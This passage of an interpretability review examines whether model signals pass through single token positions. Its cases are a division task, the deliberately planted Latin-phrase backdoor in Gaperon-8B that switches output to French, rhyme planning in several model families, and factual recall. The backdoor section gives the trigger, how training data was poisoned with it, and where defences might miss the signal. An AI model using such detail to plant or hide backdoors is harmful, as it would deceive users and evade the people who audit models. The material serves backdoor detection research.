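| Shallow to deep | 0–2 | 55.85% |
| Either | 0–9 | 32.06% |
| Deep to shallow | 4–9 | 99.75% |
| Deep to shallow | 2–9 | 91.04% |
| Deep to shallow | 1–9 | 35.06% |

Layer 1 has the largest effect. Layers 0 and 1 are enough for 91 percent accuracy when layers 2 to 9 are blocked, and layer 0 contributes little on its own. This doesn't fit a route that mainly delivers quotients refined in later layers.

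However, the later links still support 73 percent accuracy when layers 0 and 1 are blocked, far above the 32 percent that remains when the output cannot read $D$ at all. Blocking layers 0–1 lowers accuracy by about 27 percentage points and blocking layers 2–9 lowers it by about 9, but blocking both lowers it by 68, which is 32 points more than the two separate drops combined. This interaction suggests that early and late reads are partly redundant, although accuracy can exaggerate interactions.

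A knockout shows when the output needs the route, but not what the route carries. To find out, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values at the token for $D$ with those from a donor prompt, but only when the output positions attended to that token. They did not replace the state at $D$ or the output positions' own states, so the original queries were still available when patching began.

The first patching test covered layer 1 alone, with donors that differed only in $D$. The networks gave the donor's answer in 67.63 percent of cases and the original answer in 25.11 percent. One network gave the donor's answer in only 42.72 percent of cases, compared with about 80 percent for the other two. That network had also lost the most accuracy when layers 2 to 9 were blocked, so it seems to rely more on reads in later layers.

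They then patched all ten layers, using donors that differed in one input at a time. Donors with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer. When the donor had a different $D$, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The position of $D$ contains information about the quotient, but the output positions take only the value of $D$ from it.

Even if patching $N$ has no effect, a redundant route could in principle go undetected, because direct links from $N$ might override a quotient read from $D$. The study's search for a sparse circuit provides some evidence against this. It kept an attention route only if cutting it reduced accuracy, and it kept direct routes from $N$ and $B$ to the output, so the quotient at $D$ couldn't fully replace them. The resulting circuits used about 20 percent of the possible layer-by-layer links and had a mean accuracy of 93.40 percent. Darade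 and Thorat describe them as sufficient, but not as unique or minimal.

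## A language-switching trigger in Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues applied many of these tests to one behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter model and concluded that the behaviour depends on a single token position. It is a backdoor, a response that someone plants in a model during training and that a rare input, the trigger, later sets off. The trigger is three Latin words, which the model splits into nine tokens. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives them as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". When they follow English text, the model continues in French.

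According to Kulumba and colleagues, attention gathers the signal at the last of the nine tokens, and "there is no redundant parallel pathway through other positions". Their experiments support this well for the last few layers and the first word of the output, but less clearly for the middle layers.

### How the model learned the trigger

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open English-French models that they deliberately poisoned so researchers could study a harmless backdoor. For the French trigger, they added 25,600 samples to the training data and used each one once. Each sample starts as ordinary English text, breaks off at the trigger and continues in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reprints one in which an English list of community organisations continues after the trigger with "écoles" (schools). On 1,000 newer web documents,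 the French trigger made Gaperon-8B switch to French 98.9 percent of the time, and a different trigger made it switch to German 98.3 percent of the time.

French always starts right after the trigger in these samples, so the model learned to predict the first French word from the trigger's ninth and last token. Kulumba and colleagues also put the trigger at the end of their prompts, so the ninth token is both a source position, because it supplies part of the trigger, and the readout position.

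### Three phases

Kulumba and colleagues used 100 prompts with five random corruptions (seeds) of each. Their logit difference compares French with English vocabulary, so a positive value favours French. The median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens lowered the median to −0.5, and only 12 percent of shuffled prompts favoured French, compared with 98 percent of triggered ones. But reordering the trigger's three words preserved most of the effect. A reordered trigger can end in a different token, so the gathering is probably not tied to the token that normally comes last.

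In the account that Kulumba and colleagues give, the signal goes through three phases. The 32 layers have numbers from 0 to 31.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the other eight tokens into the ninth. When the researchers restored the ninth token's clean state in a corrupted run, recovery rose along an S-shaped curve over the layers, most steeply at layers 4 and 5.

In the middle layers, the ninth token's residual stream carries the signal upwards in a form that language probes don't detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French states from English ones, and the probes classified the triggered states as English even at layers where ablating those states removed the behaviour. The signal was also roughly at right angles to the average difference between French and English states, computed from 30 sentence pairs. This result is weaker than the probe result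 because the pairs shared a common direction only up to about layer 5.

The readout happens in layer 31, where the last MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French words. This MLP accounts for about 62 percent of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and the attention sublayer of layer 17 accounts for another 22 percent. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the remaining 16 percent to many small contributions and to interactions.

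### The evidence for one position

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the behaviour needs the ninth token's state by replacing that state with a corrupted one in the triggered run, one layer at a time. They also ablated the trigger tokens cumulatively, from first to last, beginning at layer 28.

| Ablated positions | Layers | Corruption | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth token | each layer separately | noise | above 100% |
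| Ninth token | 5, 15 and 31 separately | ordinary English words | about 95% |
| First eight tokens together | from 28 | noise | near 0% |
| All nine tokens | from 28 | noise | about 108% |

Ablating any one of the first eight tokens from layer 28 also had little effect, while ablating the ninth alone removed the behaviour.

The cumulative test includes every position that could carry the signal, because the causal mask prevents the English text before the trigger from carrying it. If ablating more positions never restores the behaviour, then by the two-test rule the results determine the outcome of ablating any combination of the nine positions from layer 28 onwards. This is strong evidence against another route in the last four layers.

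### Noise and ordinary words

In 6 of 10 examples that Kulumba and colleagues read, noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. For their check with ordinary words, they used 30 prompts, again with five seeds each, and drew the replacements at random from a list of 50 common words, such as "the" and "of".

The two methods gave recoveries within about 3 percentage points of each other for restoring the ninth token's state at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP. At layer 3, however, restoring the state recovered 1 percent of the gap with noise and 47 percent with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the heads in layers 4 to 7 still read the other eight positions after the restoration. If those positions contain noise, the heads write meaningless values into the ninth token's stream and the restored signal is lost.

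They conclude that all their structural claims hold under both methods, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. The claim about the rise is hard to accept, because 47 percent of the gap is already recovered at layer 3. The midpoint of the curve must therefore lie close to that layer, and much of the gathering has happened before the heads in layers 4 to 7 act. The result for the last MLP is much more secure.

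The ablation percentages also need care, because they depend on different baselines. The corrupted runs had a median logit difference of −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with ordinary words. Combining these medians with the mitigation figures gives a rough idea of where each ablation left the model:

$$5.5 - 1.08 \times 6.4 \approx -1.4 \quad \text{(noise)}, \qquad 5.5 - 0.95 \times 7.9 \approx -2.0 \quad \text{(words)}$$

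The ablation with ordinary words moved the model further from French, although its percentage is lower. It took the model well below −0.7, the value for a prompt with no trigger, so the missing 5 percent is not leftover French signal.

The results at layer 31, the last layer, give another reason not to read the 5 percent as a weak second route. Replacing the readout position's state after this layer should reproduce the corrupted run's output exactly, for a mitigation of 100 percent, but Kulumba and colleagues report values above 100 percent with noise and about 95 percent with words. Perhaps they replaced the state before the layer had finished its work, or took the replacement and the baseline from different random corruptions. Whatever the cause, deviations of this size occur even where there is almost no room for a bypass, so similar deviations at layers 5 and 15 are not evidence of one.

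### What ablating the ninth token can't show

The conclusion that the circuit is "a single-position pipeline" rests largely on ablating the ninth token at every layer. Kulumba and colleagues don't discuss the following objections, based on the architecture and their prompt layout.

At the top of the network the result is guaranteed, because the ninth token is the readout position.

Before layer 3, the ablation removes part of the trigger itself, because the state at the ninth token mostly encodes that token's own identity. Replacing that state has much the same effect as misspelling the last Latin word. A model that depends on the whole trigger will then fail to recognise it, even if information from the other eight tokens reaches the output by separate paths. Mitigation above 100 percent at layer 0 therefore shows that the model depends on the ninth token, but not that information from the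 other tokens has gathered there.

The informative layers are those in between, roughly 8 to 27. After an ablation at layer 10, for example, the first eight trigger tokens still have their clean states, and attention in 21 later layers could read them again, but the model still doesn't switch to French. Either those reads can't rebuild the signal, or they could have, but the replacement destroyed the query they need (the lost-query problem). Using ordinary words instead of noise doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a head may attend to the Latin tokens only when the ninth token's state already indicates a trigger.

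"No parallel pathway" could also mean two things here. One is that only the ninth position can deliver the signal directly to the output, which is true of any readout position. The other is that the remaining eight tokens contribute nothing more once the gathering phase ends at layer 7, and this claim needs evidence.

### A second supply at layer 17

The cumulative ablation doesn't test this, because it begins 20 layers too late. A knockout experiment in the paper's appendix gives some reason for doubt. Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the trigger tokens' keys and values in one layer at a time, and the effect was largest at layers 0 and 17.

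They also ran the knockout cumulatively in both directions. Moving up from layer 0, the logit difference was strongly negative from the start. Moving down from the top, the knockout had no effect in the first few layers, then gradually weakened the signal until it reached layer 17. Reads of the trigger tokens therefore still matter at layer 17, ten layers after the gathering phase is supposed to have ended.

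The upward version broke the behaviour at layer 0. If the early and late reads could replace each other, it would have needed to reach the late layers first. The pattern looks more like a behaviour that needs both sets of reads, although a knockout at layer 0 also stops the trigger tokens from attending to one another, which may damage the signal at its source.

If the switch to French required a late read, the ninth token would not be a bottleneck in the middle layers. The late read is not a redundant route in the usual sense, because it can't produce French on its own. But a path that leaves the fourth trigger token at layer 16 and enters the ninth at layer 17 bypasses the ninth token at layers 8 to 16, so the bottleneck would begin at layer 17 rather than layer 7. Someone who monitored the ninth token at layer 12 would see only part of the signal, although overwriting the state there would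 still switch the behaviour off.

However, the knockout's effect has two other possible explanations. First, the ninth token is itself a trigger token, so the knockout may also have zeroed its own key and value. Layer 17 might then be moving information within the ninth token's state, a possibility Kulumba and colleagues raise. Second, the zeros could have disrupted the layer in other ways.

Kulumba and colleagues tested the role of layer 17 by zeroing its attention output, knocking out its heads one at a time and patching its attention. None of these experiments reduced or induced the switch to French enough to establish what the layer does. They conclude that the 22 percent effect is positive on average but unstable, and that it may come from a subset of prompts on which particular heads respond strongly. A second route that exists for only some prompts would fit this, and averaging over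 100 prompts could easily hide it.

The restoring experiment provides evidence on the other side. Restoring the ninth token's state at a given layer is equivalent to ablating the other eight tokens from that layer on, so each recovery figure also gives a mitigation figure for those eight.

| Layer from which the first eight tokens are corrupt | Mitigation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3, with noise | 99% | 100 minus the recovery of 1% |
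| 3, with ordinary words | 53% | 100 minus the recovery of 47% |
| 28, with noise | near 0% | cumulative ablation |

The first eight tokens go from very important to irrelevant somewhere between layers 3 and 28. If they still supplied 22 percent of the effect at layer 17, recovery should level off near 78 percent after the gathering phase and rise again at layer 17. Kulumba and colleagues instead describe a single S-shaped rise at layers 4 and 5. This favours the view that layer 17 mainly reads the ninth token's own state, at least on the average prompt. Per-prompt curves would show whether recovery has a second step on some prompts.

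### The same trigger against fake ones

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, by Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, studies French and German triggers in the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter versions of Gaperon. Its fake Latin triggers resemble the real ones more closely than noise or common English words do. The researchers copied states from a run with a real trigger into a run with a fake one and measured the change in the log probability of the first word of the continuation.

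In the 8-billion-parameter model, both signals appeared at the last trigger token within the first 7.5 to 12.5 percent of the network's depth, or about layers 2 to 4. This is slightly earlier than the gathering phase Kulumba and colleagues reported, and it fits their layer-3 result with ordinary words better than their result with noise. In the largest model, the signals formed within the first four to seven layers.

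Lasnier and colleagues only restored states in this experiment, so the results help show where the signal gathers but add little evidence against a second route.

Layer 17 is harder to dismiss because, in their study of individual heads, head 26 of that layer was among those that responded most to both the French and German triggers. So was head 17 of layer 27. If the two studies number the layers the same way, both heads lie in the range that the cumulative ablation leaves out. The head study doesn't establish whether these heads read the first eight trigger tokens or the ninth token's own state.

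Lasnier and colleagues also found signs of a different kind of redundancy, among heads. They ablated the heads that both the trigger and ordinary language control seem to use, and measured how well the model predicted the rest of the text. Predictions of German got worse at all three model sizes, but predictions of French hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers attribute the French result to redundant pathways created by a large amount of French training data. Several heads could write the same signal into the ninth token's residual stream, so redundancy among heads is compatible with a bottleneck at one position.

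The smallest model has a clearer exception. Its German signal forms at an intermediate trigger token and moves to the last one only around layer 12 of 16. A defence that assumed the signal was at the last trigger token in earlier layers would probably work for French but fail for German.

Kulumba and colleagues couldn't extend their analysis to German in the 8-billion-parameter model because the patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They suggest that the model knows too little German. This explanation is doubtful, because the trigger works 98.3 percent of the time and Lasnier and colleagues obtained clean German results from the same model. The results may differ because one study scored a whole vocabulary of German words and the other scored a single expected word.

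### Feature ablation over longer outputs

Antoun and colleagues build on the single-position result. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an internal state as a small number of active features, and looked for features that respond to the trigger. They took positive examples only from the trigger's last token, reasoning that any useful feature must be visible there. They therefore could not find a separate signal at another position, so the study does not independently test the bottleneck.

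It does measure outputs of up to 64 tokens, whereas the logit difference covers only the next token. In the best French result at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the selected features from the residual stream lowered the share of French outputs from 82 to 3 percent over 100 prompts. Features of the attention and MLP outputs at that layer could identify the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them had practically no effect. These are the best results from a search over many autoencoders, with no correction for that selection.

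Removing the selected features at layer 31 did not reduce the share of French outputs, which was 71 percent before and 77 percent after. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice already made. The result doesn't contradict Kulumba and colleagues, who replaced the entire state at that layer rather than three features of it. The success at layer 15 doesn't confirm that one position is enough to control a long output, because the intervention continued during generation and could also have acted on the new tokens.

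### Experiments that would decide

The most useful change to the prompts would be to add a few neutral English tokens after the trigger. This would separate the ninth trigger token from the readout position, so the architecture would not guarantee a bottleneck at the ninth token at any layer above the embeddings. If ablating that token's state at layer 10 removed the switch to French, and restoring only that state brought the switch back, this would be evidence of a learned bottleneck at the end of the trigger. If information from all nine trigger tokens instead reached the last neutral token directly, the original result would mainly reflect where the prompt ended.

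This experiment requires a trigger that still works after a delay. In Gaperon's training data, French followed the trigger immediately, so a few English words in between might prevent the switch to French, and the test would then provide no evidence about routes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt has minimal effect in models with triggers for harmful responses. Such models would be good candidates if Gaperon failed the preliminary check.

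Researchers could repeat the cumulative ablation on the existing prompts, starting at layer 8 instead of layer 28 and using ordinary words as replacements. If ablating the first eight tokens still had no effect, the ninth would be the only carrier from that layer on. If mitigation reached about 20 percent, repeating the test from later layers would show where the model last reads useful information from those eight tokens. Adding the tokens to the ablation one at a time, in several orders, would show which of them supply that information. Results for individual prompts matter as much as the average because the layer-17 effect is unstable.

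Cutting attention links could separate the two main explanations for layer 17. A researcher would block the ninth token from attending to the other eight in that layer, but leave its own key and value in place. If the logit difference fell, the other tokens would be supplying new information. If it fell only when the ninth token could no longer attend to itself, layer 17 would be processing information that had already reached that token. Blocking attention to eight ordinary English tokens in the same layer would give a baseline for the side effects of cutting links.

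The outputs should also be longer, because the position that predicts the second word can attend to all nine trigger tokens, whose keys and values are still intact in every layer below an ablation. Corrupting the ninth token's state after layer 31 changes one predicted word but none of the keys or values available to later positions, so the model might produce an English word and then switch to French. To test this, researchers could ablate the ninth token at one layer while the model processes the prompt, let it generate 64 tokens without further ablation, and record the language of each part. They should also force the first word to be English in a run with no ablation, since an English word alone may be enough to stop the switch.

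Finally, none of the Gaperon experiments includes a known second route, so it is unclear how reliably the tests would detect one. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) provides such a control for a different model, in which two modules normally exchange information through a shared workspace. The researchers added a direct connection between the modules and disabled the workspace on a random half of the training examples, so the model had to learn to use the connection. In one resulting model, they then replaced the contents of each route with contents from other examples.

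| Routes replaced | Correct answers out of 512 |
|---|---|
| None | 364 |
| Workspace | 268 |
| Direct connection | 240 |
| Both | 109 |

The choice of replacement had a large effect. Setting the direct connection to zero, rather than replacing its contents, left 363 answers correct, so a researcher who only zeroed it could have concluded the connection did nothing.

A similar control for Gaperon would be to train a copy of the model further on triggered text, overwriting the ninth token's state at layer 12 in half of the examples. In those examples, the copy could produce French only by reading the other trigger tokens again in later layers. If it learned to do so, Kulumba and colleagues' tests should detect the new route. If the tests missed it, their negative result for the original model would be weaker.

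## Rhyme planning across model families

The Gaperon prompts end at the trigger, so the suspected bottleneck is also the readout position. In rhyming couplets, these positions are separate. The model reads the first line and writes a second that should rhyme with it, with the rhyme word coming about eight tokens after the line break. The architecture therefore doesn't force information about the rhyme through any position at the end of the first line, so a bottleneck there would have to be learned.

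Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Three places could hold the rhyme:

- The last word of the first line, here "fright". This is the source position, and every later token can attend to it directly.
- The newline that ends the first line. It can attend to "fright" and might serve as a collecting position from which later tokens read the rhyme.
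- The tokens of the second line. Each one becomes the readout position when the model predicts the next, so the rhyme must reach the token just before the rhyme word in any case. The model could fetch it only at that point, or earlier in the line.

### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families of open-weight models. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the model's rhyme word from the state at one position and layer. They tested the probes on another 200 couplets.

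In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline were much more accurate than probes at any token of the second line. The accuracy gap between the newline and the first token after it grew with model size, rising in Gemma 3 from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. On ordinary prose, a probe that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so this advance information isn't present in all text.

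A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance, although the task needs no planning. Similarly, the newline might contain the rhyme just because some heads there attend to the previous word, whether or not later computation uses it.

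### Changing the rhyme

To find out what the models use, Ma and Rui made five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The prompts also include the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that". They patched states from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one position and layer at a time, let the model finish the line 20 times, and measured the share of completions that rhymed with "fear". As a control, they replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from a sentence about the weather, and the completions almost never rhymed with "fear".

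Replacing the newline's state at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in 63 percent of completions (95 percent confidence interval 48 to 78). Replacing the newline's state had little or no effect in every other model. Replacing the last word's state had a large effect in most of them, reaching 74 percent at the best layer in Qwen3-32B (interval 55 to 93) and 86 percent in Llama-3.1-70B (74 to 96). Ma and Rui also replaced the states at one position in all layers at once.

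| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing any one token of the second line's opening in this way never produced the new rhyme.

Probes can decode the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the patching results show that the newline is not a bottleneck. If it were, replacing its states at every layer would have changed the rhyme about as often as replacing the last word did.

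The layer-by-layer results for the last word are more informative than its column in the table. Replacing a source word's states from the bottom of the network upwards is much like changing the word itself, so an effect is expected there. But in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect stayed high even when Ma and Rui replaced the state late in the network, after the newline could have copied the original word over dozens of layers. Later tokens in these models seem to get the rhyme directly from the last word, and any copy at the newline doesn't override it.

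The null results for the newline do not rule out a weak newline route. In the single-layer tests, the confidence intervals allow for such a route changing the rhyme in up to 21 percent of lines for Qwen3 models and 9 percent for Llama 3 models. The all-layer results suggest a smaller effect, with upper limits of 5 percent for Qwen3-32B and 7 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but those limits treat 100 completions from five pairs of prompts as if they were independent.

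The design of the patch leaves a larger gap in the evidence. The patched newline carries "fear", but the last word still carries "fright". If later heads give priority to the last word, the newline could hold a complete spare copy of the rhyme and still score zero. To detect a spare copy, a researcher would have to remove the rhyme from the last word and leave the newline unchanged.

### From the last word to the newline

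In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's state has a strong effect in the early layers, but the effect drops sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, the effect of replacing the newline's state rises. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Before the handoff, attention has not yet copied the rhyme to the newline, so a change to the last word also reaches the newline. After it, the newline already has the original rhyme, so changing the last word has much less effect. Replacing the state of the comma between the last word and the newline, which is a separate token in Gemma 3, has almost no effect at any layer.

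Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the newline to the last word. The top three, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, put 95 to 99 percent of their weight on that word. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 percent of completions.

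Path patching from the last word through these five heads to the newline produced the new rhyme in a higher share of completions, 57 percent, which is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Patching MLP outputs at the newline also had no effect, so the transfer appears to depend on attention.

Oddly, the three heads most focused on the last word achieve nothing by themselves. The fourth and fifth heads may carry most of the signal, or several heads may need to write the new rhyme before it outweighs the old one, which the unpatched heads are still writing. Ma and Rui always added heads in the same order, so their results fit both explanations. Replacing the fourth and fifth heads without the first three would help to distinguish them. Five also isn't a sharp boundary, since sets of five to nine heads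 scored between 44 and 57 percent under path patching, and larger sets scored lower.

These results all come from five prompt pairs. At layer 33, the new rhyme appeared in at least 40 percent of completions for every pair, and in 90 percent for one, so the newline effect is real and not confined to one couplet. But five pairs are too few to estimate how often the newline controls the rhyme in couplets generally, or to show that other rhymes use the same five heads. Drawing more completions from each prompt would not help with either question. Ma and Rui also picked layer 33 because it had the highest score among 62 layers on these same pairs, so its score would probably be somewhat lower on new couplets.

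The word "handoff" can also overstate the result, because tokens in the second line may still attend to the last word in earlier layers. They have access to its keys and values in every layer, and replacing its state at layer 35 leaves those below layer 30 intact. The drop near layer 30 therefore shows only that changing the last word's state in later layers has little effect while the newline holds the original rhyme.

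### Is the newline Gemma's only route?

The all-layer results for Gemma-3-27B hint at a second route. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's states, the new word also affected the newline's states, so the resulting 85 percent includes every route and can serve as a rough ceiling. Replacing the newline's states gave 67 percent, about four fifths of that. In the cases that make up the difference, the original word may have influenced the second line directly and outweighed the replacement.

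However, those lines may not have rhymed with either word. The score counts only completions that take the new rhyme, so lines that kept the old rhyme and lines that lost their rhyme both count as failures. If most of the remaining third still rhymed with the original word, the case for a direct route would be much stronger.

A score equal to the ceiling wouldn't have ruled out a second route either. The newline's "fear" might have overridden a last word that would have been enough on its own, as the competing answer did in Bruijns and colleagues' small transformers.

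Ma and Rui didn't change both positions together, but *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested them jointly in the same model, Gemma-3-27B. It used attention masks to block attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both, and compared the results with an unmasked run. One score measured how often the second line rhymed. Another measured whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, by deleting the first line and the second line's final word and letting the model fill in the ending again. With only one position blocked, the model still rhymed and planned well, although its planning score was highest with no mask. With both blocked, it could no longer do the task well.

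This result matches what we would expect from two redundant positions, where either is enough. It is evidence against the newline being a bottleneck, but two details of the experiment limit that conclusion.

One question is how far the mask extends. According to Maar and colleagues, it stops information from flowing out of the masked token to later positions. Taken literally, this means that masking the last word would also stop the newline from getting information from it. The newline would then have almost nothing to pass on, and masking the last word alone should have destroyed the rhyme. It didn't, so the newline could probably still get information from the last word, unless the rest of the first line was enough to predict how that line would end.

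Blocking attention to one position also shifts its weight to the others, as in any attention cut. Maar and colleagues examined the smaller Gemma-2-9B in detail and found two heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. Both attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline. If heads in Gemma-3-27B work the same way, blocking the newline forces them to put its share of the weight on the last word. The experiment then shows that the last word can supply the rhyme directly, but this route may contribute much less when nothing is blocked. Maar and colleagues still suspect that some information bypasses the newline in the intact model, because steering there was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

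The missing experiment would replace the states at both positions with ones that favour no particular rhyme, such as averages over first lines with many different endings, and measure how often the second line keeps its original rhyme.

| States replaced at every layer | If the newline is the only route | If either position is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Newline | rhyme lost | rhyme kept |
| Last word, with the newline held at its original states | rhyme kept | rhyme kept |
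| Both | rhyme lost | rhyme lost |

The middle row holds the newline fixed because it would otherwise attend to the neutral last word and lose the rhyme too. The top row distinguishes between the two hypotheses. The bottom row checks that no third position, such as the comma, can supply the rhyme. Running the same three conditions on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the decodable copy at the newline can supply the rhyme when the last word no longer does.

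### Where other studies find the rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran their main experiment on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they subtracted the average state for first lines with one rhyme from the average state for first lines with the other, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

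Ma and Rui obtained the same contrast when they repeated their own test with steering vectors. In Gemma-3-27B, the newline's success rate rose to 85 to 95 percent in layers 30 to 40. A multiplier of 1.5 exaggerates the difference between the two rhymes, so this result isn't evidence that the newline normally has that much control.

Internal features in two of the models fit the steering results. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to the rhyming words but not at the newline.

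Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters using transcoders, which are networks that approximate an MLP's output with a small number of active features. Their account explains how a model can rhyme without a collecting position. The larger models write most of the second line with little sign of planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme's sounds are active. Similar features then appear in the second line. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Without any intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in only about 60 percent of couplets.

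These models look up the rhyme when they need it, so they gain little from a copy at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the words leading up to a steered rhyme did not suit it any better than the original words did. Maar and colleagues found more evidence of such preparation. When they removed the first line and the ending of the second, the remaining words led all 23 models to a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen's test was different because it compared two versions of the line while steering the model.

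The idea that the newline is a special planning site comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises the result. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Transcoder features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline. At each position in turn, the experimenters suppressed these features and added one for "green". The ending changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time.

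This may not make the newline a bottleneck in Claude. Maar and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study did not analyse activations at the last word of the first line, "it". The study steered features that represent whole words the model might write, but activations at "it" could represent the rhyme as a sound. In that case, steering "rabbit" features there would have no effect, even if the model also used that position to choose the second line's rhyme.

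Jacopin looked for the same planning site in four small open models and did not find it. The most direct test used Gemma-2-2B and pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. Replacing the newline's state at every layer gave the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The newline states in each pair differed, so this is another case where information is present but doesn't steer the rhyme. Without the patch, the model kept the original rhyme in only 357 lines, so even complete control by the newline would probably have changed only a few hundred.

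Jacopin's steering results also show how a prompt's layout can mislead. In one experiment the prompt ended at the newline, so the model predicted the first word of the next line from that position. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards "around" there made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but did not redirect the rhyme. Some of the lines that began with "around" also happened to end with it or a similar sound, so the steering seemed to have a small effect on the rhyme until Jacopin excluded them.

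| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changes the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3 (0.6B to 70B) | patching whole states | last word in most models; also the newline in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models (1B to 32B) | steering vectors | last word in all; also the newline in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | steering transcoder features | end of the first line, in the larger models |
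| Jacopin | four open models (0.6B to 2.6B) | steering features; patching in Gemma-2-2B | not at the newline |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | steering transcoder features | newline |

Size alone can't account for these differences. Gemma-2-9B responds at the newline, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B forms a planning site there, but they did not test Gemma 2. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, isn't the cause either, since Maar and colleagues found the newline effect in both Gemma models with and without it.

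Differences in how the models split text into tokens do not alone explain why the newline matters more in the Gemma models. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends in a comma, which Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge with the newline into one token, while Gemma 3 keeps a separate token for the line break. But the first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, and their Qwen and Llama models still showed little effect at the newline. Something else in the design or training of the two Gemma models must matter, and none of the studies identifies it.

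The studies also disagree partly because the Anthropic study looked for a particular word, while most of the work on open models looked for any word with the right sound. When Maar and colleagues steered the newline towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The newline in these models may mainly encode the sound of the rhyme, with the specific word determined later, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to represent candidate words before the line begins.

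## Other positions that gather a signal

Besides the newline in Gemma-3-27B, researchers have proposed that a signal collects at the last token of a name, the full stop at the end of an instruction, and the last token of a prompt that teaches a task by example. Most of the experiments only restore the state at such a position, so they test whether it is sufficient, but they rarely test whether the model has a second route.

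### The last token of a name

For factual recall, the proposed position is the last token of the subject. When Meng and colleagues restored its state in layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, the model regained 47 percent of the probability that their noise had removed. More than half stayed lost while the other positions at that layer were corrupted, so a second route could run through the earlier tokens of the name or the words after it.

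However, the figure is an average over 1,000 statements at a fixed layer. If the best layer varies from one fact to another, the average understates how much this position can restore. Noise may also leave a trace of the name at positions the researcher treats as corrupt. Li and Janson distinguish total ablation, in which the replacement is independent of the prompt, from partial ablation. Adding noise to an embedding is only a partial ablation, because the result still depends on the original token.

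Geva and colleagues knocked out attention to all the subject tokens together, so their results don't show whether heads read only the last token of the name or the earlier ones as well. Zhang and Nanda found that, measured by logit difference, the MLP outputs at the middle subject tokens mattered nearly as much as those at the last one. The middle tokens may pass all their information on through the last one, or later positions may read them directly.

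To test for redundant routes, a researcher could choose a layer where the last token of a name has already gathered information from the earlier tokens, then ablate the last token alone, the earlier tokens alone, and all of them together.

### The end of an instruction

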